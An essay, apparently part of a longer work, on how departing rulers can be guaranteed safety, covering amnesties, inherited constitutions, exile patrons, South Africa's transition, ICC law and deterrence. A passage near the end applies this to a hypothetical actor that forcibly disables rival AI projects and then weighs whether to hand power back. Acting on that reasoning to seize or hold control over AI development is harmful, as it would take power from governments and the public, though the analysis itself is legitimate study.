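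Talaat Pasha, who directed the deportation and killing of the Ottoman Empire's Armenians in the First World War, escaped to Berlin in 1918. A court in Constantinople condemned him to death in his absence, but Germany did not give him up. In March 1921 Soghomon Tehlirian, an Armenian whose family had died in the massacres, shot him in the street. A Berlin jury acquitted Tehlirian after a two-day trial.

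The penalty in the game has no effect on such people, because it applies only to a government that breaks its promise. It could even make a private killing more likely. A government that is afraid to arrest a former ruler can withdraw some of his bodyguards or fail to investigate threats against him. If somebody then kills him, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the government broke its promise, so a guarantor will hesitate to punish it.

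### What other rulers learn from a breach

Culpable leaders went into exile less often after Pinochet's arrest, which suggests that a broken promise also changes what rulers elsewhere expect. Krcmaric gives the example of Kim Jong-il of North Korea, who reportedly saw rulers without nuclear weapons fall and concluded that he should never give up his own.

Rulers have few cases to learn from, so each one has a large effect on their estimate of the risk. If a ruler knows of four exiles similar to the one he is offered, and one ended in betrayal, a simple average puts the risk at 25%. That is just low enough for him to leave if he has an even chance of keeping power. A second betrayal raises the average to two in five, or 40%, and he stays. Three more exiles would then have to end safely to bring it back to 25%.

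In practice the recovery would take longer than that arithmetic implies. People learn of a betrayal immediately, but nobody can be sure an exile was safe until the ruler has died a natural death. Idi Amin's exile took 24 years to meet that standard.

The people who break a promise also bear little of this harm. Sierra Leone got its trial, and Nigeria got its meeting at the White House. The harm fell on mediators elsewhere, who had to persuade other rulers that their hosts would be more reliable, and on people caught in wars that those rulers then had more reason to prolong. A government deciding whether to keep its word will usually leave such harm out of c, so it will break some promises that the world would be better off having it keep. Whether the trials justify that harm is a separate question.

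Nigeria gave way because its president wanted something from Washington. Rulers may therefore look for a host that wants little from the governments demanding their arrest, or one strong enough to refuse them, rather than rule out exile altogether. Having such a host could be why Assad's refuge in Moscow has lasted so far, although Russia's interests could change too.

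## Choosing a protection that lasts

A host country that wants little from a ruler's enemies can protect him well, but only if he is willing to live abroad. Anyone choosing among his other options should ask who would lose by breaking the promise after he steps down. In the amnesty game, the new government kept its word only when it would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking it. To last, a protection must keep those losses high after the ruler has left office.

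### A constitution written before departure

A constitution can make an amnesty harder to repeal, and it also sets how voters elect parliament and who commands the army. A ruler who writes one while he still controls the country can use these rules to give his allies enough power to defend him later.

Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, tested whether this works, using 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. A democracy inherits an autocratic constitution, on their definition, if it operates under one created during the dictatorship. A country that wrote a new constitution, or went back to one from an earlier democratic period, falls in the other group. They took the rulers' fates from *Archigos*, so punishment again means exile, jail or death within a year. These are the results for the last ruler before each transition:

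| Constitution of the new democracy | Transitions | Rulers punished | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the dictatorship | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| New, or restored from an earlier democracy | 59 | 14 | 24% |

The article reports the rates as 4% and 12%, but those are shares of all 113 transitions. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in thirty. The gap remained when Albertus and Menaldo controlled for how the ruler took power, how long he had ruled, the country's income and civil war. It grew from 15 to 19 percentage points when they controlled for the ruler's record in international crises and wars.

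A difference of that size could change some rulers' decisions. In the stay-or-leave example, a ruler with a 60% chance of keeping power leaves only if the risk of punishment is below about 14%, so he would leave at 9% but not at 24%.

As with Goemans's figures, the one-year limit makes both rates too low. Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, who left office in 1988, counts as unpunished, although a court sentenced him to death in 1996 and he was later pardoned. Albertus and Menaldo also found that former dictators lived longer under inherited constitutions. This is some evidence that the benefit lasts, but those who lived longer could still have spent years in prison.

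Chun's case shows another limitation of the measure, which records when a constitution was written but not whether it protects anyone. South Korea's constitution counts as inherited from the dictatorship, even though it was written in 1987, after mass protests had forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections.

The sample also treats several European countries as undemocratic until they widened the vote, so it includes prime ministers of Belgium, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden who were in little danger of prison. All five count as unpunished, but leaving them out raises the punishment rate among rulers with inherited constitutions only from 9% to 10%.

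Albertus and Menaldo then looked for ways an inherited constitution might protect a ruler, using yearly data on democracies since the Second World War. Democracies with inherited constitutions were 22 percentage points more likely to use proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes and so lets a small party of the old regime into parliament. They were 15 points more likely to have a right-wing party leading the government. Their armies were about a third larger relative to population, which makes soldiers' anger more dangerous. They were also 34 points less likely to let voters directly elect both the local executive and the local council, which helps powerful families keep control of local politics.

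Bulgaria illustrates the first channel. When its last communist-era leader, Andrey Lukanov, faced corruption charges, the former communists held only 44% of the seats in parliament but got the government to drop the case. No share of seats can protect against assassination, though, and a gunman killed Lukanov in 1996.

The evidence for these channels links inherited constitutions to each of the four features, but Albertus and Menaldo did not test whether countries with those features punished their former rulers less.

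### Strong rulers or strong constitutions

A ruler who can impose a constitution on his successors is probably powerful in other ways, and that other power may keep him out of prison. Suppose constitutions have no effect, and that strong rulers face a 5% risk of punishment and weak ones 30%. If four-fifths of the rulers who leave a constitution behind are strong, compared with a quarter of the others, the punishment rates will be 10% for those who leave a constitution and 24% for those who don't, which is almost exactly the pattern in the data.

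To rule this out, Albertus and Menaldo looked for factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but do not otherwise affect the ruler's fate, and chose the age of the state and whether the dictatorship's legislature had real power over the executive. An old state has the officials needed to impose a constitution, and a working legislature makes it easier to manage the assembly that drafts one. When they used only the differences in constitutions that these two factors predict, they still found that rulers were punished less where the constitution was inherited.

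This method works only if neither factor protects a ruler in any way other than through the constitution. That is doubtful, because politicians in an old state with a working legislature may be used to settling disputes by bargaining, and may spare a former ruler whatever the constitution says. Albertus and Menaldo ran a statistical test for this problem, but it checks the two factors against each other, so it can miss a flaw they share.

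The estimates also look too large. They range from about −0.9 to −1.4 in the linear models, which would normally mean that an inherited constitution cuts the chance of punishment by 90 to 140 percentage points, yet only 23% of the rulers in the wider sample were punished. Albertus and Menaldo caution against reading these coefficients as probabilities, but their size still suggests that the two factors reflect more than the effect of the constitution.

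The individual cases are more persuasive. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Hastings Banda of Malawi had been very powerful, left no constitution in force and were punished. B. J. Habibie of Indonesia was weak, kept the old constitution through the transition and was left alone. A ruler's strength and a surviving constitution are therefore separate factors, although three cases cannot show how much each matters.

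Both probably contribute. A constitution gives the old regime's supporters a clear point at which to resist together, and its opponents must agree on a replacement before they can remove it. But it does little for a ruler who leaves by force. The five punished rulers with inherited constitutions include Slobodan Milosevic, whom mass protests drove out in 2000, and Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay, whom a general overthrew in 1989. A mediator should therefore not promise a losing ruler the full 15-point benefit. The protection also isn't permanent. Chile kept Pinochet's constitution but in 2005 abolished its unelected senators and let the president dismiss military commanders again.

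### Keeping an office or a party

Some rulers keep another post after handing over the main one, as Pinochet did when he stayed on as army commander. The post protects them only while the people who carry out orders still obey them. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 but remained chairman of its Security Council, supposedly for life. During violent protests in January 2022, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, took the post from him. Nazarbayev stayed free, but his nephew went to prison for embezzlement later that year.

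Myanmar's generals made their position harder to undo with a 2008 constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and required more than three-quarters of the votes for important amendments. Elected politicians therefore could not remove the army's privileges without its consent. The ruler, Than Shwe, retired in 2011 and nobody prosecuted him. But the army seized power again in 2021, which shows that an army strong enough to protect a former ruler can also end the democracy that replaced him.

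A party that can still win elections offers similar protection with less risk of a coup, and even in opposition it may be able to block a hostile law. But the party must still want to protect its former leader. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola stepped down in 2017 in favour of João Lourenço, from his own party. Lourenço's government soon froze the assets of dos Santos's daughter and put his son on trial, and a court sentenced the son to five years in prison in 2020. Lourenço gained popularity by attacking his predecessor's family.

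### Protection from abroad

A foreign patron can protect a former ruler more easily than a new government at home can, because it mostly just has to refuse requests for his return. Saudi Arabia, which sheltered Amin, also took in Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011 and kept him until he died in 2019. Zimbabwe has sheltered Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia since 1991 and did not give him up when an Ethiopian court sentenced him to death in 2008. He kept his refuge after his host, Robert Mugabe, was removed from power in 2017.

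Neither Saudi Arabia nor Zimbabwe is a member of the ICC. The Saudi government had oil and powerful allies, and Mugabe already had such poor relations with the West that sheltering a wanted man hardly made them worse. Both hosts therefore had less reason to give way to pressure than Nigeria had over Charles Taylor. But a host can demand silence or political favours, and the exile has little power to refuse.

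An outside guarantor has to do more than a patron, because it must be ready to penalise a country it doesn't control, possibly years after the crisis. Walter's evidence that guarantors help to end civil wars mostly concerns the transition, when troops are on the ground, but a former ruler needs protection for the rest of his life.

Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia received a weak guarantee. He left in January 2017 as troops from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, entered the country. ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations declared that they would work with the new government to protect his safety, his property and his right to return, but they named no penalty for a breach. The government later seized much of his property, and in December 2024 ECOWAS itself approved a special tribunal for crimes committed under his rule. Equatorial Guinea, which hosts Jammeh, has protected him more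 than the declaration has.

### Successors with something to hide

A promise can also last because breaking it would hurt the people who made it. In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), the political scientist Monika Nalepa uses this idea to explain why former communists in parts of Eastern Europe escaped punishment for so long.

Communist rulers in Poland and Hungary negotiated their way out of power in 1989. One risk they faced was *lustration*, the practice of checking whether public figures had worked with the secret police and exposing those who had or barring them from office. The opposition signaled that it would leave them alone. It soon won power and could have broken that assurance, yet Hungary passed its first lustration law only in 1994 and Poland in 1997. Czechoslovakia, where the regime collapsed without a comparable bargain, passed one in 1991.

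Nalepa's explanation is that the secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition. Opposition leaders knew there were informers, but not how many or who they were. The departing communists had a much better idea. Disclosure could therefore ruin the opposition's own members, and the more informers its leaders thought it had, the less willing they were to open the files.

This changes the amnesty game without adding a guarantor. In that game, the new government gained 3 by breaking its promise. If it would lose 12 by exposing its own informers, it will keep the promise whenever it thinks the chance of exposing them is above one in four, even if it isn't certain that the files are damaging.

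Nalepa compares the communists to a kidnapper in a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling. The kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim could reassure him by handing over evidence of a crime the victim has committed, so that each can ruin the other.

Poland faced the danger in June 1992, when the interior minister sent parliament a list of politicians recorded in the files as secret police collaborators. The list included President Lech Wałęsa, the former opposition leader. Parliament dismissed the government within a day.

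The protection weakened as new parties emerged, whose younger members had less to fear from the files and so could demand lustration at little risk. Nalepa uses this to explain why lustration laws eventually passed. A government may also stop fearing the files if it opens them privately and finds them harmless.

Election results could also explain these dates. Voters returned the former communists to government in Poland in 1993 and in Hungary in 1994, so their parties could delay or soften any law. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of these elections from that of fear of the files. The secrets also protected people better against exposure than against prosecution for violence. Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's last communist leader, spent years defending himself in court over martial law and the shooting of workers in 1970, and died in 2014 without a verdict.

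### What De Klerk told his last Cabinet

South Africa's transition from apartheid, its system of white minority rule, combined written promises with secrets on both sides. President F. W. de Klerk held his final Cabinet meeting on 25 April 1994, two days before the country's first democratic election, which Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) won.

The government declassified the minutes of that meeting in February 2026, and they became public at a judicial inquiry in August. The Namibian's *Declassified document shows ANC were favourable to offering indemnity to apartheid-era crimes* (2026) quotes them. De Klerk and his justice minister, Kobie Coetsee, told their colleagues about discussions with Mandela on granting further indemnity (protection from prosecution) for politically motivated crimes. According to the minutes, ANC leaders "at this stage, are positive about the indemnity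 process".

The quoted words are weaker than the agreement Thamm (2026) describes in *Declassified 1994 Cabinet minutes reveal Mandela, ANC agreed to indemnity*. They record one side's impression of the other's attitude, without setting out terms, making clear who would benefit or preventing the ANC from changing its mind. The minutes may also be incomplete, since Soggot and Hess (1997), in *Tampering with pre-1994 history*, reported that other Cabinet records from the period looked "sanitised".

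De Klerk did not secure a broad amnesty, though he may have thought he had. His government had wanted a blanket amnesty, while most other parties wanted applicants to tell the truth first. The interim constitution promised amnesty for political offences but left the conditions to later legislation, according to the final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC). The same report says that De Klerk authorised the release and indemnity of about 80 to 100 people just before the election, "allegedly without consultation" with the ANC. This suggests that he and the ANC had no settled agreement.

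Many members of the security forces also applied for indemnity in those last days. In January 1995 the new justice minister, Dullah Omar, discovered a collective application covering 3,500 policemen, with the former ministers Adriaan Vlok and Magnus Malan among the names. Pope (1995) reported in *SA police denied indemnity for apartheid misdeeds* that Mandela's Cabinet, which included De Klerk and others from his party, decided that none of them had acquired indemnity. The law required applicants to specify their offences, and these applications specified none. Because De Klerk had left protection until the final week, his successors could reject it on a procedural defect alone.

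A law passed later in 1995 offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes. The ANC and De Klerk's party had agreed in Cabinet to hold the hearings in private, but campaigners persuaded parliament to open them. About 7,000 people applied, and by November 2000 roughly 850 had received amnesty and 5,400 had been refused, according to ABC News' *Former South African president denies impeding investigation and prosecution of apartheid-era cases* (2026). Thabo Mbeki, Mandela's deputy and successor, says in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) that former generals told the ANC in 1996 they would not apply unless De Klerk and his ministers did too.

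People who had not applied, or whose applications had failed, could still face trial. The commission referred about 300 cases to prosecutors, but only a handful were successfully prosecuted. The inquiry, due to finish in December 2026, is examining whether politicians stopped the rest.

One explanation resembles Nalepa's. Major-General Dirk Marais, a former deputy chief of the army, told researchers that ANC leaders and generals held secret talks until 2004 because neither side wanted its own people charged. He called this "the quid pro quo", according to Daily Maverick's *The secret 'Pact of Forgetting' and the suppression of post-TRC prosecutions*. An association of former policemen had also compiled files that could help prosecute senior ANC members, including Mbeki.

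Vusi Pikoli, the chief prosecutor from 2005, described a similar fear inside the government. In an affidavit included in Unfinished TRC's *Bundle 31 Mr. L. Jafta Cross Examination* (2026), he recalled a meeting about the case against Vlok for the attempted murder of Frank Chikane, a churchman whom security police poisoned in 1989. He wrote that one minister worried that prosecuting Vlok would lead to calls to prosecute ANC members. Vlok pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended sentence.

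Mbeki denies there was any deal and told the inquiry the idea was "a complete fabrication". He says he met former officers to encourage them to take part in the truth commission, and he blames prosecutors for the lack of trials. Sydney Mufamadi, a former police minister, also denies taking part in secret talks to protect the generals, according to Channel Africa's *Former SA Minister denies secret apartheid deals*. But Penuell Maduna, who was justice minister until 2004, confirmed that he met generals in February 2003 to discuss a new amnesty law. Channel Africa's *'SA post-TRC amnesty talks failed over blanket immunity demands'* reports his evidence that the talks collapsed because the generals would not disclose their side's abuses.

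In July 2021, De Klerk's foundation wrote that an "informal agreement" had led prosecutors to suspend apartheid-era cases, as *A hero abroad, De Klerk's evasiveness drew ire in South Africa* reports. This apparent admission is weaker than it looks, because the foundation's chairman, Steward (2022), later explained in *FW de Klerk was not aware of a NPA deal* that the statement relied solely on a former policeman's court papers.

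The evidence for a formal pact is therefore thin, but mutual fear does not require one. If each side expected that prosecuting the other would lead to trials of its own people, both could hold back without promising anything. Such restraint has an advantage over an amnesty because it leaves no text for a parliament or court to strike down. Lost evidence and dead witnesses also made trials harder, so fear cannot explain every abandoned case. De Klerk died in November 2021 without standing trial. The protection is weaker for those still alive, because victims' families have kept pressing for trials and the ANC leaders with the most to hide are ageing or dead.

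### Combining protections

How much a ruler gains from combining protections depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose he has two, each with a 30% chance of failing, and either alone would keep him safe. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 9%. If the same event would destroy both, the chance is still 30%, slightly more than a ruler with an even chance of keeping power will accept. A friendly constitution and a strong party could both be lost in one landslide election. A party at home and a patron abroad are less likely to fail at the same time, although the ruler must be able to reach the patron before he needs protection.

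| Protection | Who enforces it | Protects against | Leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution written before departure | Old elites and soldiers who benefit from its rules | Hostile laws and trials at home | Foreign courts, private revenge | Opponents gain the votes to amend it, or the ruler falls by force |
| Reserved seat or army command | The ruler and those still loyal to him | Arrest at home | Foreign courts, cases against relatives | He retires, or his successor takes the post away |
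| Exile under a strong patron | The host government | Courts and enemies at home | Assassins, the patron's own demands | The host changes its government or wants something from his pursuers |
| Outside guarantor | A foreign state or organisation | A breach by the new government | Years after the guarantor's attention moves on | The guarantor names no penalty or decides not to impose it |
| Successor with secrets | The successor's fear of exposure | Opened files and trials that could spread to both sides | Private revenge, courts the successor doesn't control | New leaders have nothing to hide, or the secrets come out |
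| Influence for the ruler's party | Party members in parliament and government | Hostile laws and political trials | Foreign courts, rivals inside the party | The party collapses or turns on him |

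## Weighing the cost to victims and to deterrence

When a favorable constitution, a foreign patron or a frightened successor keeps a former ruler out of court, the people his forces tortured and the families of those they killed lose the chance to see him tried. They rarely take part in the talks, and their claim to justice does not depend on whether a trial would benefit anyone else. *Justice, Truth, Peace*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, treats punishment as something wrongdoers can deserve and reparation as something victims can deserve, whatever the consequences, and finds arguments from good consequences harder to assess. On this view, a mediator who promises a ruler safety is giving away a claim that belongs to the victims.

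Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, doubts that desert can justify international trials, because no sentence is proportionate to mass murder. He thinks their main purpose should be to make such crimes rarer. This raises a second objection to exit guarantees, because a ruler who expects protection has less reason not to commit them.

Suppose a ruler with the values in the stay-or-leave example faces an uprising. He has a 50% chance of staying in power, and if he loses he can still escape abroad. Shooting the protesters would raise his chance of staying in power to 70%. If exile is safe whatever he does, restraint is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 to him and shooting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, so a ruler without scruples shoots. If shooting would expose him to a risk q of punishment abroad, its value falls to 82 − 42q, and he holds back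 once q is above about 0.29.

With these numbers, 0.29 is also the risk below which a ruler with an even chance of keeping power agrees to leave. A guarantee that persuades him to leave therefore also makes the massacre worthwhile, if he expects the guarantee beforehand. The exact match is a coincidence, but the conflict between getting rulers to leave and deterring massacres is general. In this example, even certain punishment after a defeat would not deter a ruler who thinks a massacre would raise his chance of survival to 95%.

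A ruler also needs soldiers who will obey him. Dancy and colleagues cite an argument by Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn that lower-level officials follow illegal orders more readily when they expect an amnesty. Protecting a ruler's subordinates, as Maduro wanted, therefore weakens deterrence more than protecting the ruler alone. But leaving subordinates unprotected gives them a reason to stop the ruler from stepping down.

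### The people a deal would save

But people who would die in another year of war have a claim too. Charles Taylor left Liberia on 11 August 2003, and a week later the warring parties signed the agreement that ended the civil war. Refusing him refuge in order to try him sooner could have led to many more deaths in Monrovia. A guarantee can even give a ruler some reason for restraint, if further killing would cancel it. Without one, a ruler who already faces life in prison risks little more by ordering another massacre.

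The strength of this reply depends on how likely the deal is to stop the killing. Dancy studied amnesties that governments passed during and after civil wars and found that fighting continued or resumed after many of them. Amnesties helped only when they followed the end of the fighting, and they worked better as part of a peace agreement. Those that covered serious abuses had no visible calming effect. Most of this evidence concerns whole groups of fighters, so a deal that removes one ruler could still work. But a mediator should have a specific reason to think the war will end when the ruler goes.

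### Whether the threat of trial prevents mass killing

Krcmaric found that culpable rulers now avoid exile, but he also argues that this deters atrocities, because a ruler who may one day need to flee has a reason not to commit crimes that would close off escape. In his 2015 dissertation, he compared how often leaders began mass atrocities before and after Pinochet's arrest in 1998, and found that they were about five times less likely to do so afterwards. His 2020 book, *The Justice Dilemma*, also concludes that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders, using statistics on the onset of mass killing and a case study of Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso.

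Compaoré had ruled for 27 years when crowds rose up in October 2014 against his attempt to extend his term. His forces killed some protesters, but he resigned within days and fled to Ivory Coast. He may have resigned rather than escalate because he wanted to keep exile open, or because he doubted that his army would carry out a massacre.

The statistical evidence for deterrence is weaker than the evidence on exile. Every ruler who might commit an atrocity faced the new threat of prosecution at once, so the deterrence test has no comparison group like the one in the exile study. The Cold War had also ended a few years earlier, and the superpowers had stopped arming many of the governments that killed civilians on a large scale. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of that change from the effect of the courts.

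A fivefold fall is also surprisingly large for this mechanism, because the threat took away exile, which was rare even among rulers in serious trouble. Rulers may still have valued the option highly, as people value insurance they never claim on.

If both of Krcmaric's effects were real and as large as he estimates, deterrence would matter more than longer wars. If ten rulers would each begin a mass killing when they felt safe, in wars that last five years, the total would be 50 years of killing. If the threat of trial stopped eight of them and doubled the length of the other two wars, the total would fall to 20 years. It would rise above 50 only if the threat stopped fewer than five of the ten. But this calculation is about a policy applied to all rulers. A mediator trying to end one war sees the lives a deal would save there, while weaker deterrence would endanger people in other countries.

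Joyce Leader, a retired American ambassador, accepts in her review *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution* (2021) that both effects exist, but she would keep trials and wants governments to combine them with better conflict prevention. That is sensible before a war starts, but it doesn't help a mediator decide what to offer a ruler who is already fighting one.

Dancy reviews research on the ICC itself, which has found mixed results. Courtney Hillebrecht found that combatants in Libya behaved better immediately after the court issued statements and warrants. In Kenya, joining the court made little difference, but state violence declined once the court began an investigation. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, atrocities increased around the conviction of one rebel leader in 2012 and fell around the surrender of another in 2013. Jacqueline McAllister found signs that the court deters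 rebels in African civil wars but not governments, perhaps because rebels have been easier to arrest. This weakens the deterrence argument here, since the people who ask for exit guarantees are mostly rulers.

Dancy compares countries statistically by the number and length of the sentences that international courts have imposed on their nationals. Countries with more punishment tended to have less atrocity-level violence over time. But many of the sentences concerned Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, where violence had been so extreme that it would probably have fallen anyway. Dancy thinks sentences work mainly by communicating that such conduct is unacceptable, and only in some situations by frightening people. If so, a deal that gives a ruler a comfortable public retirement could do harm by suggesting that such conduct is acceptable, even if no other ruler used it to judge his own chances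 of escaping punishment.

### What trials and amnesties do after a transition

After a dictatorship ends, the new government has to decide how far to punish past abuses. In *Does Transitional Justice Work?*, Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009) looked at which choices were associated with better human rights and democracy. Ten years later, they tested this again with Dancy and others, using more countries and better data.

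| | Olsen and colleagues | Dancy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 91, from 1970 to 2004 | 111, from 1970 to 2010 |
| Trials alone | No clear effect | Less torture, killing and political imprisonment |
| Amnesties alone | No clear effect | Better civil and political rights |
| Trials and amnesties together | Improvement, with or without a truth commission | No extra benefit |
| Truth commissions alone | Worse results | Not tested |

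Olsen and colleagues call their explanation the "justice balance": trials hold people to account, while amnesties keep supporters of the old regime from overthrowing the new one. After a regime collapses, the new government can try some people and pardon the rest. After a negotiated transition, it should begin with an amnesty and hold trials once democracy is secure. But their data contain few countries that tried officials without also granting an amnesty. In Latin America, seven of the eight transitions with trials also had amnesties, so the region provides little evidence about the effect of trials alone.

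The later study, by Dancy and colleagues, counted prosecutions, verdicts and amnesties, whereas earlier work had usually recorded only whether a country used them. It found that ten guilty verdicts were associated with an improvement of about 0.6 points on an eight-point scale of freedom from state violence. Each amnesty was associated with an improvement of about 0.14 points on a similar scale of civil and political rights. These effects are small compared with the outbreak of a civil war, which lowered the first score by about 1.4 points. The study also found no sign that prosecutions provoked massacres the following year. Combining the two policies did not help, and each amnesty slightly weakened the link between prosecutions and less violence.

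Neither study can show whether a guarantee would persuade a ruler to leave, because both begin after the transition. Their recommendations could even make rulers harder to persuade. Olsen and colleagues write that amnesties can help as long as campaigners "find ways to circumvent or overthrow" them. *The Justice Balance* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2010) likewise recommends trials after an initial blanket amnesty. This sequence may be best for the new democracy, but it is the broken promise that rulers fear, and they will not leave if they expect it.

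### What the law forbids

No treaty bans every amnesty. Several oblige governments to prosecute particular crimes, and an amnesty for those crimes would break that obligation.

| Crime | Main rule | Room for an amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Genocide Convention, 1948 | None, because states must punish it, even when rulers commit it |
| Grave war crimes between states | Geneva Conventions, 1949 | None, because states must try suspects or hand them over |
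| Torture | Convention against Torture, 1984 | None for member states, which must extradite suspects or refer them to prosecutors |
| Crimes against humanity | Custom and court rulings, with no general treaty in force | Disputed, though several courts have rejected it |
| War crimes in civil wars | Mainly custom | Disputed, and widely considered unlawful |
| Rebellion and taking part in a civil war | A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | Wide, because the protocol encourages amnesty after the war |

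A government can therefore lawfully pardon a ruler for staging a coup or stealing money, subject to its own constitution. The limits matter most for culpable leaders, who have the strongest reason to want a guarantee. United Nations policy also bars its mediators from endorsing amnesties for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

A national amnesty does not bind the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court can act if the country where the crimes took place, or the accused's home country, is a member or has accepted the court's authority over those crimes, or if the UN Security Council refers the situation. Even then, it must leave a case alone if a country is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, has genuinely investigated and decided not to prosecute, or has already held a proper trial. An amnesty without an investigation meets none of these conditions. The prosecutor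 may decline an investigation that would not serve "the interests of justice", and the Security Council can suspend a case for a year at a time. But the prosecutor can reconsider and the Council can fail to renew the suspension, so a ruler can't count on either for lifelong protection.

Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam tested these rules in 2018, when he argued that the ICC could not try him because a Libyan court had already done so and a 2015 Libyan law had then given him amnesty. The judges who first heard the argument rejected it in April 2019. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I rejects Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi’s admissibility challenge*, they found that the law excluded murder and added that amnesties for crimes against humanity are incompatible with international law.

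In March 2020 the ICC's appeal judges unanimously agreed that the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi could go ahead (*Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi case*, 2020). REDRESS's *Admissibility of Gaddafi case at the ICC renews prospect of accountability* explains that the amnesty law required repentance and steps towards reconciliation with victims, and Gaddafi had offered neither. But the judges did not endorse a general ban on amnesties, which Close (2020) describes as backtracking in *The ICC refrains from affirming a general ban on amnesties*. Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza wrote separately that amnesties for the gravest crimes are unlawful (REDRESS, *Saif Gaddafi*). The court has therefore not settled how it would treat an amnesty whose conditions a suspect had met.

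### Giving up part of the punishment

Under a conditional amnesty, offenders must give something in return, usually the truth. South Africa's amnesty gave some victims' families facts that a trial might never have produced, but it also barred them from suing. The family of Steve Biko, whom police had beaten to death in 1977, challenged the amnesty law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996.

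Amnesty in exchange for a full confession attracts people only if they expect to be prosecuted when they refuse. Many South African generals took the risk of refusing and were not prosecuted. The offer is also less attractive to a ruler than to a policeman, because a full confession gives evidence to foreign prosecutors, whom the amnesty doesn't bind.

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas granted amnesty for rebellion but only reduced the punishment for war crimes and crimes against humanity. People who fully admit those crimes early in the process receive five to eight years of restricted liberty and work for victims' communities, while those who contest the charges and lose can spend up to 20 years in prison. The ICC prosecutor closed a long-running examination of Colombia in 2021 but kept the right to reopen it. In September 2025 the agreement's special court gave seven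 former FARC leaders the maximum of eight years for kidnappings. The arrangement has held partly because Colombia investigates and sentences people, as the ICC's rules require.

A deal could also protect a ruler from execution or prison while leaving victims free to sue him. In the stay-or-leave example, suppose lawsuits reduce the value of retirement from 40 to 25. A ruler with an even chance of keeping power would then leave only if the risk of prison were below 20%, rather than 29%. A more reliable promise about prison could make up for this moderate loss.

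Victims may get little from such lawsuits, though. In the 1990s American courts awarded victims of Ferdinand Marcos almost $2 billion from his estate, but the victims have collected only a small part of it. Lawsuits may also uncover evidence for a later prosecution, so the ruler would want the promise of no prison to come from someone who could still keep it after the evidence came out.

### Waiting until the crisis to make an offer

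Governments could try to keep the deterrent by offering safety only once a war or uprising has begun. By then the atrocities have happened, so a deal can no longer encourage that ruler to commit them. But this is time inconsistency again, and the next ruler can see that governments offer safety when a crisis comes.

Kydland and Prescott's example of a flood plain works the same way. A government that wants nobody to build there can announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this build anyway.

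The earlier example of an uprising shows how a record of deals can affect a ruler's choice. If he is certain to be punished without a deal, the ruler shoots when he thinks his chance of getting one is above about 71%. Suppose that seven of the last ten rulers in his position received safe exile. He puts his chance at 70% and holds back. If the next ruler also gets a deal, the record becomes eight in eleven, or 73%, and the ruler after him shoots, even though each deal may have saved lives in its own country.

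A mediator can limit this damage by making the guarantee cover only crimes committed before the offer and cancelling it if the killing continues. The ruler then has a reason to stop at once, but a future ruler can still commit his crimes early and wait for an offer. Leaving prosecution to an independent court that mediators can't overrule would protect deterrence better, but some rulers who would have left under a deal will fight on.

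Governments dealing with a stabilizing actor would face the same conflict, although this is inference, since no such actor has existed. If they promised safety before anyone had disabled rival AI projects, disabling them would become less risky, both for a group trying to prevent a catastrophe and for one that only wanted power. If they refused to promise safety afterwards, the actor would have a reason to stay in power. Waiting to offer safety until afterwards would not avoid the problem, because a group planning to disable its rivals could predict the offer. Deterrence might matter less while the actor could still block every other attempt, but it would matter again after the handover, when someone else might try the same thing.

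## What followed attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes

No one has forcibly shut down every rival AI project, so nobody knows how those who lost theirs would respond. The closest cases are attacks in which one state disabled another's nuclear programme to stop it from building a bomb. Such attacks are relatively rare, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Some, like Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, took place during a war between the two countries, so retaliation for the raids can't be separated from the rest of the fighting. Five others are more informative: Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's programme, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the war on Iran that began in February 2026.

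### Iraq's secret programme after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and Israel lost no aircraft. Israel boasted publicly about the raid (Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, 2009, *The Attack on Syria’s al-Kibar Nuclear Facility*).

Iraq did not strike back after Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. Its army had been fighting Iran since September 1980, and it had few ways to hit Israel. The consequences for Israel were mainly diplomatic. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter jets for about two months. The roughly 40 missiles Iraq fired at Israel in early 1991 are poor evidence of revenge, because Iraq fired them during the Gulf War, when Saddam Hussein wanted to provoke Israel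 into joining and so split the coalition against him.

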